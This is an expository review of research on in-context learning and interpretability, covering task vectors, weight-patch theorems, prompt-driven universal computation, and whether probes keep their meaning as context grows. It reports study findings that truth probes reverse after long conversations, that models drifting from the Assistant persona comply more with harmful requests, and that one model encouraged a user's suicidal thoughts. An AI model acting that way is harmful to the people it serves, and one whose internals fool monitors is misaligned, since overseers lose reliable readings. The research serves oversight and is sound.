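The critique does not refute the worked example. Deutch and colleagues stress that Dai and colleagues were writing about gradient descent on W, the whole network, while the synthetic studies concern gradient descent on a small function such as y = w·x. The critique's results are strong evidence against gradient descent on W as an account of this language model, but they provide little evidence about gradient descent on a small function.

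### Vectors that carry a task

Other research starts with language models and examines what information from the examples remains in the activations. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that the model compresses all the examples into one vector, which controls how the rest of the network processes the new input.

To test this, a researcher gives the model pairs of opposites such as "hot → cold", followed by a new word and an arrow, and saves one layer's activations at the last arrow as a vector. The researcher then gives the model a different word and an arrow, without examples, and replaces the activations at the arrow with the saved vector. If the model responds with the opposite of the word, the vector has carried the task. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring the model to do nearly as well with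 the vector as with the examples, and better than with neither.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the information to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output on normal examples, then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task, and restored the average output of one head at a time. They selected the heads that did most to bring back the right answer. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) use the same procedure in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* Adding up the selected heads' average outputs gives a "function vector", which can make the model perform the task even in ordinary prose that looks nothing like the original examples.

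These heads may also matter more than induction heads. According to *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads develop out of induction heads as training continues and are the main drivers of in-context learning. If so, Olsson and colleagues found an early stage of the mechanism.

The method has limits that matter for interpretability. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that both kinds of vector tend to work only at key tokens, such as the colon just before an answer, and that attempts to transfer tasks with function vectors failed in Google's Gemma 3 models. Different sets of heads can also produce equally effective vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how far their output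 on a task differs from their average on ordinary text. In one comparison, only two of the ten heads selected this way were also selected by the older method, yet the best vector from each set scored 0.40.

Finding a task vector also doesn't explain how the model formed it from the examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) calls this mechanism poorly understood and conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples. If so, the vector would be closely related to w in the gradient-descent construction, which after one step is 0.1 × Σ yᵢxᵢ, also a sum over the examples.

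### Learning a task or recognising one

An older account says that a model mostly recognises tasks and seldom learns them. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually sticks to one topic and style. To predict its next word, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading. Examples in a prompt then work as evidence about a hidden "concept", c:

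```
p(answer | context)  =  sum over c of  p(answer | c, context) * p(c | context)
```

As examples accumulate, the probability concentrates on the concept they share. Xie and colleagues trained networks on synthetic documents with this structure and reproduced several behaviors of large models, including sensitivity to the order of examples. In-context learning also appeared in LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, so the effect does not depend on the transformer architecture.

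*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the account to large models and to activation steering. If adding a vector to a model's activations and adding examples to its prompt both change which concept the model infers, that would explain why they can have much the same effect.

The Bayesian account describes the answer a good learner should reach, and the gradient-descent account describes a way of computing it, so the two can be compatible. Von Oswald and colleagues note that the algorithm in their networks can be written as Bayesian inference with the correct prior. The accounts differ mainly over how much of what a model learns from context is new. If a model only chooses among concepts it acquired in training, researchers who studied it thoroughly could in principle list those concepts beforehand, but no such list would be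 complete if the model can also fit rules it has never encountered.

Recent experiments suggest that when language models learn from context, they do something between pure memorisation and applying a general rule for copying symbols. Niu and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, on patterns made of random tokens. The models could continue patterns that they almost certainly hadn't seen before, which rules out pure memorisation. But they did worse when the patterns used rarer tokens, whereas a general copying rule would work equally well for any token.

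Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Process Learning*, studied a more extreme case, words whose random vectors carry no stored information. A person can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug". MultiBERT models showed a similar ability early in training, when a probe could read the part of speech of such words from their activations. By the end of training, the probe's accuracy had dropped to chance. The researchers saw the same rise and fall in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. In small models, they preserved the ability by periodically resetting the word vectors during training. A learning procedure can therefore disappear after it forms, so a finding about it may hold for one saved copy of a model but not for a later one.

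The most direct comparison of learning rules comes from Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*. To keep the model from solving the task by recognising familiar categories, they took the labels from its own activations. They chose a direction in activation space, labelled each sentence by whether its activation along that direction was positive or negative, and showed the model hundreds of labelled sentences. They tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights.

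The models learned well when the sentences' activations varied a lot along the chosen direction, and poorly when they varied little. Xiong and colleagues then compared the models' answers with those of six simple learners that worked from the same activations. A prototype learner, which averages the examples in each class and assigns a new sentence to the class with the nearer average, predicted the models' answers best. Online gradient descent and two Bayesian-style learners predicted them less well. Some of the other learners solved the task more accurately than the language models, so the models don't make the best use of their own activations.

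This evidence covers behaviour on one type of classification task, and matching behaviour well doesn't establish the mechanism. But it does make it hard to say that large models simply run the algorithm from the regression experiments. More likely, they have several procedures and the task affects which one dominates. Niu and colleagues cite work on synthetic transformers that found several algorithms competing inside the same network.

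### What can be known before the context arrives

In the worked example, someone who had only the layer's weights could predict a good deal about how it would behave in untried contexts. One layer can fit only straight lines through zero. Its step size is fixed, so it will fall short on small inputs and overshoot on large ones. Given a particular set of pairs, anyone with the weights could calculate the layer's answer by hand. But the pairs come from the context, so the weights alone don't determine whether w comes out as 1 or 2.5.

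Nobody has a learning rule that precise for large language models. The nearest thing may be the kind of limit that Xiong and colleagues measured, since it suggests which distinctions a model will pick up easily from examples. That helps someone assessing a model before release, but it only narrows the possibilities. The limit is also measured from activations on sample inputs, and the directions involved may shift as the context grows.

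Task vectors are more specific, but a researcher can extract one only after the model has read the examples. A library of vectors for known tasks could help recognise those tasks when they recur, but it could not have included the fact about the sink, which the agent learned only while working. To detect that kind of learning, someone has to read the activations or the notes while the system is running.

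## Do fixed weights mean a fixed computation?

With the same weights, the attention layer in the regression example predicted 3 for x = 3 after one pair of examples and 7.5 after another. The layer computed the same function of its full input, the examples and x together, both times. If the examples are held constant, it computes a function of x alone, and that function depends on the examples.

A model with fixed weights can perform many computations, and two lines of theory help show how many. One expresses the effect of a context as an equivalent change to the weights. The other concerns what a frozen model can compute given a suitable prompt and enough memory.

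### Rewriting a context as a change to the weights

In a transformer block, the output of attention goes to a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. The MLP first multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, W. Until the end of the next subsection, W means only this matrix, not all of the model's weights.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that removing the context and making a particular change to W gives the same output as leaving the context in place. For the current token, let a be the attention output without the context and a_C the attention output with it. The change is

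```
ΔW = W (a_C - a) a^T / ||a||^2
```

where a^T is the vector a written as a row and ||a||² is the sum of its squared entries. The formula works whenever a is not zero. W(a_C − a) is a column, and a column times a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single row. Mathematicians call this a rank-one matrix.

The proof is short. Because a^T a equals ||a||²,

```
(W + ΔW) a  =  W a + W (a_C - a)  =  W a_C
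```

and the rest of the MLP receives the same numbers that it would have received with the context. Here is a case small enough to check by hand:

```
W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]]       a = (1, 0)       a_C = (1, 1)

W (a_C - a)  =  W (0, 1)  =  (2, 1)
ΔW           =  column (2, 1) times row (1, 0)  =  [[2, 0], [1, 0]]

with the context:          W a_C        =  (3, 1)
without it, W patched:     (W + ΔW) a   =  [[3, 2], [1, 1]] (1, 0)  =  (3, 1)
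```

Without the context or the patch, the result would be (1, 0). The patch ΔW is nearly as large as the matrix W it modifies, with the square root of the sum of squared entries about 2.2 for ΔW and 2.4 for W. The theorem does not require the change to be small.

Other patches would work too, because the second column of ΔW has no effect on a vector whose second entry is zero and so could contain any numbers. Dherin and colleagues choose the patch with the smallest sum of squared entries and prove that it is unique.

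In real transformers, the attention output also bypasses the MLP and is added to the MLP's output, so the patched block must also add a_C − a to its output. Dherin and colleagues compare this added vector to a steering vector, and the matrix patch to the rank-one edits that other researchers have used to change facts stored in a model.

### Why the theorem does not by itself show learning

The hardware runs the ordinary model on the ordinary context and never computes ΔW. Dherin and colleagues claim only that the patched model, a different computation, would give the same answer.

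The patch also depends on the token. Suppose another token in the same context has attention output (0, 1) without the context and (1, 1) with it. Its patch is [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. The patch from the worked example has no effect on this token, because it affects only vectors with a component along (1, 0). A model writing a long answer would need a new patch for every token.

The theorem holds even for a network with untrained, random weights. A rank-one change to a weight matrix can make it map any nonzero vector to any chosen output, so for a single token, a patch exists whatever attention does. Because the identity also holds for a network that has learned nothing, it can't be evidence that a trained network is learning.

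Dherin and colleagues also add the context one token at a time and write the resulting series of patches as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is largely a matter of algebra, because any series of additions to a matrix can be written that way. With suitably chosen weights, the steps match gradient descent on a real task, as in the attention construction, but the general formula doesn't guarantee such a match.

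The evidence for learning has to come from experiments. Dherin and colleagues took a transformer trained on linear regression problems, gave it examples in context and calculated the patch, then separately fine-tuned the MLP weights on the same examples. Test error fell similarly in both cases, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. In this network, the patch does roughly what training would have done. But the comparison covers only regression, and Deutch and colleagues' comparison in a language model was much less encouraging.

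A stricter test is whether one patch works for every token, which would make the context interchangeable with a new set of weights. The two tokens above can share the patch [[2, 1], [1, 0]]. A third token has attention output (1, 1) without the context and (1, 2) with it. The correct result for this token is (5, 2), but the shared patch gives (6, 2). In two dimensions, two independent vectors determine every entry of the patch, so it would work for a third token only by coincidence.

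Dherin and colleagues therefore calculated patches for up to 100 sample inputs and found the single matrix that came closest to reproducing all their effects. In a one-block transformer trained on regression, this fixed patch came closer to the effect of the full context as the number of samples grew, including on inputs not in the sample. This result is more informative than the theorem, because nothing guaranteed that one patch would work well for new inputs. Whether one would work for a language model reading pages of notes is an open question.

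Other researchers have extended the theorem to transformers closer to the ones people use. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) point out that the original analysis covered only the last token and the first block, and that its treatment of the bypass didn't match standard transformers. They extend it to every position and every block, include the usual normalisation steps, and confirm the result in a five-layer transformer on regression problems. Their result covers the generation of one token, not a whole answer. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) gives a version for blocks like those in Google's Gemma models. In this version, the patch changes two matrices and a vector, and the proof requires that no entry of a certain intermediate result be zero. In both extensions, the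 patch still depends on the token.

### Running any program on a frozen model

The patch describes what one context does to one block. Researchers who study universal computation ask which computations the whole system can perform, given the right text, if its weights never change.

The standard reference point is the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer. It follows a finite table of rules to read and write on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on the tape in a suitable code. Anything that can follow a universal machine's rules and has such a tape can compute whatever an ordinary computer can.

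A language model alone can't simulate every Turing machine. If its output involves no randomness and it accepts at most 4,096 tokens, it has a finite number of possible inputs, so a finite table could in principle list its output for each one. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) adds a dictionary of stored text to serve as the machine's tape and uses Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B as the processor. On each cycle, ordinary code fetches a prompt from the dictionary, inserts the symbol at the current tape position and sends the prompt to the model. The code then carries out the variable assignments in the model's reply, one of which selects the next prompt.

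Schuurmans used this system to simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. In state A, for example, the machine moves right whichever symbol it reads, but switches to state B only if the symbol is 0. The model has to evaluate that condition and copy out the matching assignments. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but one state ignores the symbol, so there are 29 different prompts, all of which the model answered correctly.

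Those 29 checks are enough to prove that the system can run any program, because the model only receives the prompts that were checked and, with the randomness turned off, always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

The proof depends on the surrounding code, which interprets the replies and tracks the tape position. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, consider this a weakness and remove both the parsing code and the separate memory. Their model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads a long string from the front, two symbols at a time, and adds one or two symbols to the end. The system prompt lists 2,027 rules for what to add, and the model applied every one correctly.

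This computer is very slow. A single move of the simulated machine right to the end of a 1,000-symbol string takes about a billion calls to the model. A system can also be universal without anything that most people would call understanding. Schuurmans and colleagues show that, with the same reading scheme, any program can run on a table that predicts each symbol from the previous three.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a single transformer can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. They constructed its weights by hand. The prompt spells out a program using a vocabulary of 23 tokens, with instructions such as moving left on a tape or jumping to another instruction if a cell contains 0. The transformer runs the program by writing down each step, and the same prompt works for inputs of any length. A computation that takes a Turing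 machine t steps takes the transformer at most t log t written steps, up to a constant factor.

Qiu and colleagues show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, ask whether training is necessary. They first found a prompt with which a Llama 4 model correctly applied all 1,857 rules of a slightly smaller system. They then froze networks with random weights and trained only a codebook, which translates the symbols in the rules to and from the network's own symbols. They could find codebooks that made these networks follow all the rules, as long as the networks were above a minimum size that depended on the architecture.

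The codebook arguably contains some of the program, since the researchers train it until every rule works. Even so, the result suggests that training isn't what makes a model universal. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves "programmability", meaning how easy it is to find a prompt that produces the desired computation.

| Proof | Frozen model | Unlimited memory | Other assumptions |
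|---|---|---|---|
| Schuurmans | Flan-U-PaLM 540B | A dictionary outside the model | No randomness; code that interprets replies and tracks the tape position |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | The string the model extends | No randomness; an unusual way of feeding the string back to the model |
| Qiu and colleagues | A transformer built by hand | The model's written steps | No randomness; exact arithmetic; attention that selects only the best matches |
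| Lewandowski and colleagues | Llama 4, and networks with random weights | The string the model extends | No randomness; the same unusual feeding; a trained codebook for the random networks |

### Is the model a processor and the context its software?

Schuurmans compares the model in these proofs to a central processor and the external memory to a computer's working memory. If the comparison is right, interpretability researchers may be studying the wrong part of the system, because a complete description of a laptop's chip doesn't reveal whether the laptop is running a spreadsheet or a virus.

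The comparison holds almost perfectly in Schuurmans's system. The model only receives 29 different prompts, so a researcher could record every activation it will ever produce there and explain each one by saying that the model evaluates a condition and copies out the matching text. That explanation would be true at every step of every run, but the researcher would still have to read the tape to find out whether the system was sorting a list or playing chess.

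Here every context is familiar and the findings always hold, yet they don't explain what the system is doing. This problem is separate from the worry that findings may fail in unfamiliar contexts.

Even someone who has the model, the code and the stored text may not be able to predict what the system will do without running it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. A real system has finite memory, so this can be determined in principle, but there may be no practical way to do it that is faster than letting the system run.

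The comparison fits ordinary language models much less well. A processor executes any valid instruction equally reliably, but a language model's weights make some computations easy and others unreliable. Schuurmans had trouble getting even simple instructions to work. Several other models failed the test, and Flan-U-PaLM couldn't reliably handle a condition with an "else" branch, so every rule had to use a plain "if". Niu and colleagues also found that models continue patterns of rare tokens less well than patterns of common ones.

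Small error rates also compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about one chance in 22,000 of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake. The proofs avoid this by checking every possible step in advance, which nobody can do for an agent whose context changes with every call.

A trained model also supplies much of the program, whereas Qiu and colleagues' transformer needs a prompt that spells out every instruction. The game-playing agent with the searchable log got little advice about how to play, yet it wrote its own search program for the maze, and most of the know-how came from the weights. Training can also lead a model to refuse requests, and a processor has nothing comparable.

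The proofs rely on contrived prompts. They show that, for any given program, some prompt will make the model run it, but they give little evidence of what the model will do with the text it normally gets. This is a bigger problem than their assumption of unlimited memory, because it is useful to think of a laptop as a general-purpose computer even though its memory is limited too.

Lewandowski and colleagues also describe an older kind of computer, a person who follows instructions from a book and works on paper. This seems a better comparison for a trained model. Someone who knew the person well could predict which instructions they would get wrong, how they would fill gaps in the book and what they would refuse to do, but would need to see the book to know what the person was calculating.

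### What this means for findings about the weights

A study of the model reveals less about the system when more of the procedure comes from the text. When someone asks a short factual question, nearly all of the procedure comes from the weights, so explaining the model mostly explains the answer. In the 29-prompt system, nearly all of it comes from the tape. Agents that write their own scripts and notes are in between, and more of their procedure may come from text as their files grow.

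Findings about what a model can't do are especially likely to stop holding when the model is used differently. Qiu and colleagues cite a proof that transformers can't compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s) without writing out intermediate steps. Their own transformer writes out its steps, so the proof doesn't apply to it, and it can compute parity. Anyone who examines a model and concludes that it lacks some dangerous ability should therefore specify how many calls, how much memory and which tools the conclusion assumes.

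Findings about what a model tends to do should carry over better. If training mainly affects which computations are easy to bring about, as Lewandowski and colleagues argue, then researchers can look in the weights for the procedures a model uses most readily, the ones it gets wrong and the requests it refuses. Such findings are probabilistic, and a long enough set of instructions might override the tendencies they describe. The findings are still relevant to an agent with a large memory, because the same weights process every note it reads.

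The weight-patch theorem could help measure how much a particular context matters. Given a stored note, a researcher could calculate the patches it produces for many inputs. If a single fixed patch reproduced most of their effects, the note would be acting much like an edit to the model, even though the weights had not changed. If the patches had little in common, the note's effect would depend heavily on the input. Dherin and colleagues suggest that future work track these implicit updates as a model writes, in case they give early warning of made-up answers.

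## Do internal features keep their meaning as the context grows?

A simple probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results to get a score. The activations change during a long conversation, so the score can change too.

Suppose the score on a probe for French rises during a conversation. If the conversation has switched to French, the activations have moved along the probe's direction and the probe is working. If everyone is still writing English, the direction has stopped meaning French, at least in this context, and the probe is wrong. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to identify the language without using the probe.

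That is easy for French but much harder for the properties that matter in oversight, such as whether a model represents a claim as true. Lampinen and colleagues, whose work on the reversing "factuality" direction was discussed earlier, got around this by using questions whose answers they already knew.

### A direction for truth that reversed

Most of their experiments use Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They assembled yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", half of which have "yes" as the right answer. They showed the model each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded its activations as it read the answer. This let them see how the model represented both the true and the false answer, regardless of which it would have given itself. They then trained a probe to separate true answers from false ones, using 90% of a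 set of general questions and keeping the rest for testing.

The first direction they found failed on a simple prompt. The user announces that it is opposite day, and the model then answers two questions incorrectly, saying in one answer that the Earth is larger than the sun. After these three exchanges, false answers to new questions scored higher on that direction than true ones. A direction for ethics also reversed.

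One explanation is that the probe had found the answer the model was supposed to give, which normally matches the true answer because developers train models to be truthful. Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt. With that prompt, the model answered only 11.8% of general questions correctly, so a direction that works in both settings can't simply follow the model's behaviour. Their main results use this more robust direction.

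They summarise how well the direction separates the answers with a margin:

```
margin = sum over questions of [ score(true answer) - score(false answer) ]
```

If the probe gives the true answer +3 and the false one −2, the question adds their difference, 5, to the total margin. If the scores become −1 and +2 after a conversation, the question adds −3. A negative total means the probe, on average, scores false answers higher than true ones. A drift that shifts both scores equally can't cause this, because it leaves the margin unchanged.

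The researchers then gave the model two long conversations, as though it had taken part in them. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. On general questions the margin stayed roughly where it was. On questions about the conversation's own topic, it became negative both times. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

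| Questions answered correctly | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

After the chakras conversation, the model got every question about chakras wrong but still answered general science questions well. Testing it only on science questions would have revealed little wrong with its answers or its activations.

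The probe begins to work about a third of the way through the network, and the reversal is nearly the same at every layer from there on. In the consciousness conversation, the scores of all answers also drifted somewhat towards "false". This drift doesn't affect the margin, but it could cause errors in a monitor that compares scores with a fixed cut-off.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a truth direction without labelled answers, but it did worse. In 70 of 100 runs, it found a direction that classified general questions well with no conversation in the context. After a long conversation, those directions often did worse than chance, even on the general questions.

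### What sets off the reversal

Gemma had not written either conversation, so the effect might have come from feeding it another model's words. The researchers tested this by holding the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the originals as Gemma's replies allowed, and the direction reversed again.

The margin can also reverse quickly and repeatedly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one maintained that they were conscious and the other denied it. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. In another test, the researchers extended the chakras conversation with one exchange in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the model criticises its own replies. This moved the margin for chakra questions much of the way back, though it stayed below zero. It also weakened the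 margin for general questions, which the researchers had not expected.

Fiction moved the direction far less than the conversations did. The direction barely moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a language model, also named Gemma, becoming conscious. Unusual content therefore isn't enough to produce the larger shift, and the model's own part in the conversation seems to matter.

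The effect was also weaker in smaller models, which is awkward for oversight because it suggests the problem may grow as models do. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. The smallest model may make less use of its context, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. The opposite-day reversal also appeared in Qwen3 14B, a model from a different company, but that model did no better than chance on consciousness questions to begin with, which ruled out the longer test.

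In the last experiment, the researchers steered the model using a direction that predicts, just before the model answers, whether the answer should be "yes". With no conversation in the context, adding this direction to the activations made the model say yes more often to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, adding it made the model say no more often. On questions about consciousness, the effect was about the same before and after the conversation, so successful steering in one long context did not guarantee that it would work in another.

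### A changed meaning or a wrong label

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and its representations adjust to fit it. They prefer this to the idea that the model has changed its beliefs, because the direction can swing with every turn of an argument and because replayed and live conversations have similar effects.

Their account suggests that the direction's meaning may never have changed and that the researchers may have mislabeled it. Perhaps it always stood for "true according to whoever is speaking". On opposite day the speaker knows the facts and misreports them, so the direction can still separate true from false. A character who believes in chakras is sincere, so the direction follows the character's view. In an argument the speaker changes every turn, and in a story the narrator is still the ordinary assistant.

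This would help researchers, since a stable feature is easier to study. It would be less help to an overseer, who wants to know whether the model has information that contradicts what its character is saying. The steering result also fits this interpretation less well, because relabelling a direction doesn't explain why adding the same vector should push answers one way before a conversation and the other way after it. But that vector came from a different point in the text, before the answer, so it isn't direct evidence about the truth direction.

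The study has other limits, most of which Lampinen and colleagues point out. They tested only a few conversations, because each needed its own set of questions, and only a few concepts. They read the activations after the answer was in the context, so they can't show that these representations influence what the model says. Asking the question might itself change the role the model is playing. They also don't know the mechanism. The main conversations were deliberately extreme, and an agent that spends a week fixing software may never encounter anything like them.

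### Moving along a stable direction

In other cases the direction seems to keep its meaning while the model's activations move along it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, and averaged each model's activations for each role. For each model, they subtracted the average over the fully played roles from the activations of its ordinary Assistant character. The resulting direction points from other characters towards the Assistant.

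To see what happens over a conversation, they had other models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The three models being tested stayed close to the Assistant end in coding and writing conversations, but all moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

The movement seems to depend more on the current message than on accumulated history. A simple regression on the text of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The two influences overlap, because what a user writes on turn 12 depends on the first 11 turns.

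Models also complied with harmful requests more often when the previous turn had left them further from the Assistant end of the axis, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The correlation is moderate because distance doesn't show which character the model is playing. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers.

Because the direction appears to keep its meaning, Lu and colleagues can use it as a control. Their method, activation capping, leaves the model alone until it moves too far from the Assistant:

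```
h  <-  h - v * min( h·v - τ , 0 )
```

Here h is the vector of activations, v is the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 3. If the model's position along the axis is 5, the minimum is 0 and the activations don't change. If its position is 1, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the model back to 3. The researchers applied this to Qwen and Llama, at several layers at once. It cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a dangerous character, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. They picked the best of many settings, so the 60% figure may be slightly too high. Capping also helped in their longer case studies, including one in which Llama had drifted into encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

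In those cases, pushing towards the Assistant had the intended effect even after the context had changed the model's behaviour. The evidence for stability is still weaker than the evidence for the factuality reversal. Lu and colleagues had to judge the axis by its effects, because there is no set of questions with known answers for testing which character a model is playing. Their conversations were also seldom very long.

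If the role-play account is right, a model that has moved far from the Assistant along the axis may have a truth direction that no longer tracks the truth. A monitor could then treat the movement as a reason to distrust its other readings. Lu and colleagues didn't study Gemma 3, so someone would have to measure both directions in the same model to test this.

### Contexts that rearrange representations

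A context can also give familiar words new relationships. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed common words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a grid. They took a random walk between neighbouring squares and wrote down each word they reached. The model, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, was given only this list of words. To continue it correctly, the model had to work out from the list which words were neighbours, because it could not have learned this in training.

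To follow what happened inside, they averaged the activations for each word over the most recent 50 tokens and measured

```
E = sum over neighbouring words i, j of |h_i - h_j|^2
```

where h_i is the average for word i. E falls as neighbours on the grid get closer together in activation space. It would also fall if all the words collapsed to a single point, but the words stayed distinct, and a version of the measure that rules out collapse gave similar, noisier results.

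As the list grew, E fell to its minimum, and soon afterwards the model's accuracy climbed rapidly. A plot of the averages along their two main directions of variation looked like the grid. In a similar test with a ring of words, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring.

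The outcome was different with days of the week. Language models already arrange the days in a circle, and the researchers made up a ring with the days in another order. The model learned to follow the new ring, but the old circle remained in the two main directions of variation, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. A probe for the ordinary order of the days would probably still have worked, but it would have missed the structure the model was using for the task. This interpretability failure differs from a reversal because the old finding stays true and a new structure appears beside it.

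It is unclear how much a model can use such structures. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) compares a model that has to continue the walk immediately with one that has to use the layout a few tokens later, after an instruction. It reports that the models have trouble using what they have represented. With some models and layouts, the structure formed early and then degraded as the context grew. Finding a grid in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the model can reason with it.

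### What sparse autoencoders assume about time

The same question arises for sparse autoencoders. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that the usual way of training one builds in a false assumption about how text unfolds. The training minimises

```
sum over tokens t of [ |x_t - D z_t|^2 + λ R(z_t) ]
```

Here x_t is the model's activations at token t, z_t lists how strongly each feature is active, and D turns the features back into activations. The penalty R keeps most features switched off. No term in the formula links z_t to earlier tokens.

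In Bayesian terms, the penalty works like a prior, an expectation about the features before seeing any data. A penalty that simply adds up over tokens is equivalent to expecting every token's features to be independent of every other's and to come from the same distribution:

```
P(z_1, ..., z_T) = P(z_1) * P(z_2) * ... * P(z_T)
```

It follows that the usual number of active features should be the same early in a text as late in it.

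Lubana and colleagues found the opposite in two language models. The number of independent ways in which activations varied rose steadily with position in the text, and the correlation between nearby tokens also depended on their position. With 500 tokens of context, earlier activations predicted up to 80% of the variation in a token's activations.

They also proved that too small a limit on active features distorts the result. Suppose the autoencoder can use only two features at a time, but the activations near a point vary in three independent ways. Two features can't capture all that variation, so the autoencoder has to switch to different features for nearly identical activations. Someone reading the features would see a sudden change where the activations had changed slightly and smoothly. If activations vary in more ways as the context grows, a limit that was adequate for short texts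 may eventually be too small.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer predicts what it can from the earlier tokens, and a sparse autoencoder handles whatever is left:

```
x_t  =  predictable part  +  new part
```

The method requires only the new part to be independent over time. Trained on a billion tokens' worth of activations from Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed them about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders. The predictable part followed slow changes. It grouped the words of a story by event, separated the user's words from the assistant's, and recovered the layout in a word-walk task like Park and colleagues'. In that task, swapping one word's predictable code for another's changed the model's next prediction in the expected way for four of the nine words, while swapping ordinary autoencoder features didn't work for any.

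Training on a false assumption can still produce useful results. The activations at each token already contain information about the context, and an ordinary autoencoder can keep a feature active for hundreds of tokens. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.36 against the slowly changing part of the activations and 0.54 against the fast part, so they capture some of the slow structure but miss much of it. The predictable part of the new method scored 0.75 against the slow part and 0.18 against the fast part.

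Training Temporal Feature Analysis sometimes failed on Llama until Lubana and colleagues changed one component, and the split worked less well in a deeper layer. They also call for more tests that intervene on the features while a model writes. Their dialogue test used only the first 350 tokens of each conversation, and they didn't follow one autoencoder feature through a conversation to see whether its meaning reverses, as Lampinen and colleagues did with a probe. Both groups warn against assuming that autoencoder features keep a constant meaning, but neither has observed one changing.

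### Could a method that models the context keep up?

The changes would be less worrying if they followed rules, because a monitor could use those rules to correct its readings as the context grew.

The best evidence for such a rule comes from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, which applies the Bayesian account of in-context learning to steering as well. The paper works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives a concept. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. Its formula is

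```
log-odds = a*m + b + γ * N^(1-α)
```

N is the number of examples in the context and m is the strength of steering. The starting value b shows how likely the concept is without examples or steering. The value a sets how much steering counts, γ sets how much the examples count, and α makes each new example count less than the one before.

Suppose a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the examples contribute the square root of N. These values are invented for easy arithmetic.

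| Examples, N | Log-odds without steering | Probability | Log-odds with m = 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% | 6 | 99.8% |

Steering adds 2 to the log-odds in every row, but this raises the concept's probability by 10 percentage points with no examples, 38 with 4 or 16, and less than 2 with 64. Someone who found steering weak in one context could therefore find it strong in another, even though the direction's meaning had not changed. The formula also predicts that the concept becomes more likely than not at 16 examples without steering and at 4 with it.

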